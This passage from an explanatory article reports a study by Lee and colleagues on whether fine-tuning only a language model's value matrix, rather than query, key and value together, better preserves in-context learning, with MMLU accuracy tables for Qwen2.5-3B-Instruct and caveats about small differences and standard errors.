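| Value matrix, also trained on prompts with examples of w₀ | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Layers that Lee and colleagues trained at D = 5 agreed with the theory, and versions with two heads or separate key and query matrices followed the same trends.

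The prediction was tested on one language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model was fine-tuned on the humanities questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the chosen matrices. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Matrices fine-tuned | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, 7 examples |
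|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | +5.7 | −4.1 | −5.1 |
| Query | +2.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Key | +2.8 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| Value | +6.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| Value, also trained on prompts with examples | +6.0 | −1.8 | −6.5 |

The results are in the direction of the theory's main prediction. Fine-tuning only the value matrix improved performance without examples slightly more than fine-tuning all three matrices did, and it reduced performance with examples less. After all three were fine-tuned, the model did worse on humanities with seven examples (66.1%) than with none (69.3%), a reversal that the theory also predicts.

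Other parts of the theory fit less well. The model with only its value matrix fine-tuned also did worse with examples (67.8%) than without them (70.2%), although in the theory enough examples should still help it. Fine-tuning only the keys reduced performance with examples less than fine-tuning only the values, even though the theory places in-context learning in the key-query matrix. The key-only model had also learned less, which complicates the comparison. For each point it gained without examples, it lost 0.38 points with them, almost the same as the value-only model's 0.36.

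The differences are also small for a test of 1,000 questions across four subject areas. If each area had about 250 questions, the 1.7-point gap between value-only and full fine-tuning on humanities is about four questions. The published standard errors come from running the same questions three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with different questions.

The largest loss in the table is 6.5 points on STEM, in the last row. The theory predicts that training on examples of one task harms others, but much of the damage here is probably unrelated to in-context learning, because the same model's accuracy on STEM without examples fell by 18.4 points.

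Lee and colleagues also tested the model on estimating the number of words in a question, a task unlikely to have been in its training data. With seven examples, value-only fine-tuning reached 47.8% and full fine-tuning 46.6%, a gap they call too small to be conclusive. Restricting fine-tuning to the value matrix takes little effort, so developers could try it first, as long as their evaluation includes prompts with examples from other tasks.
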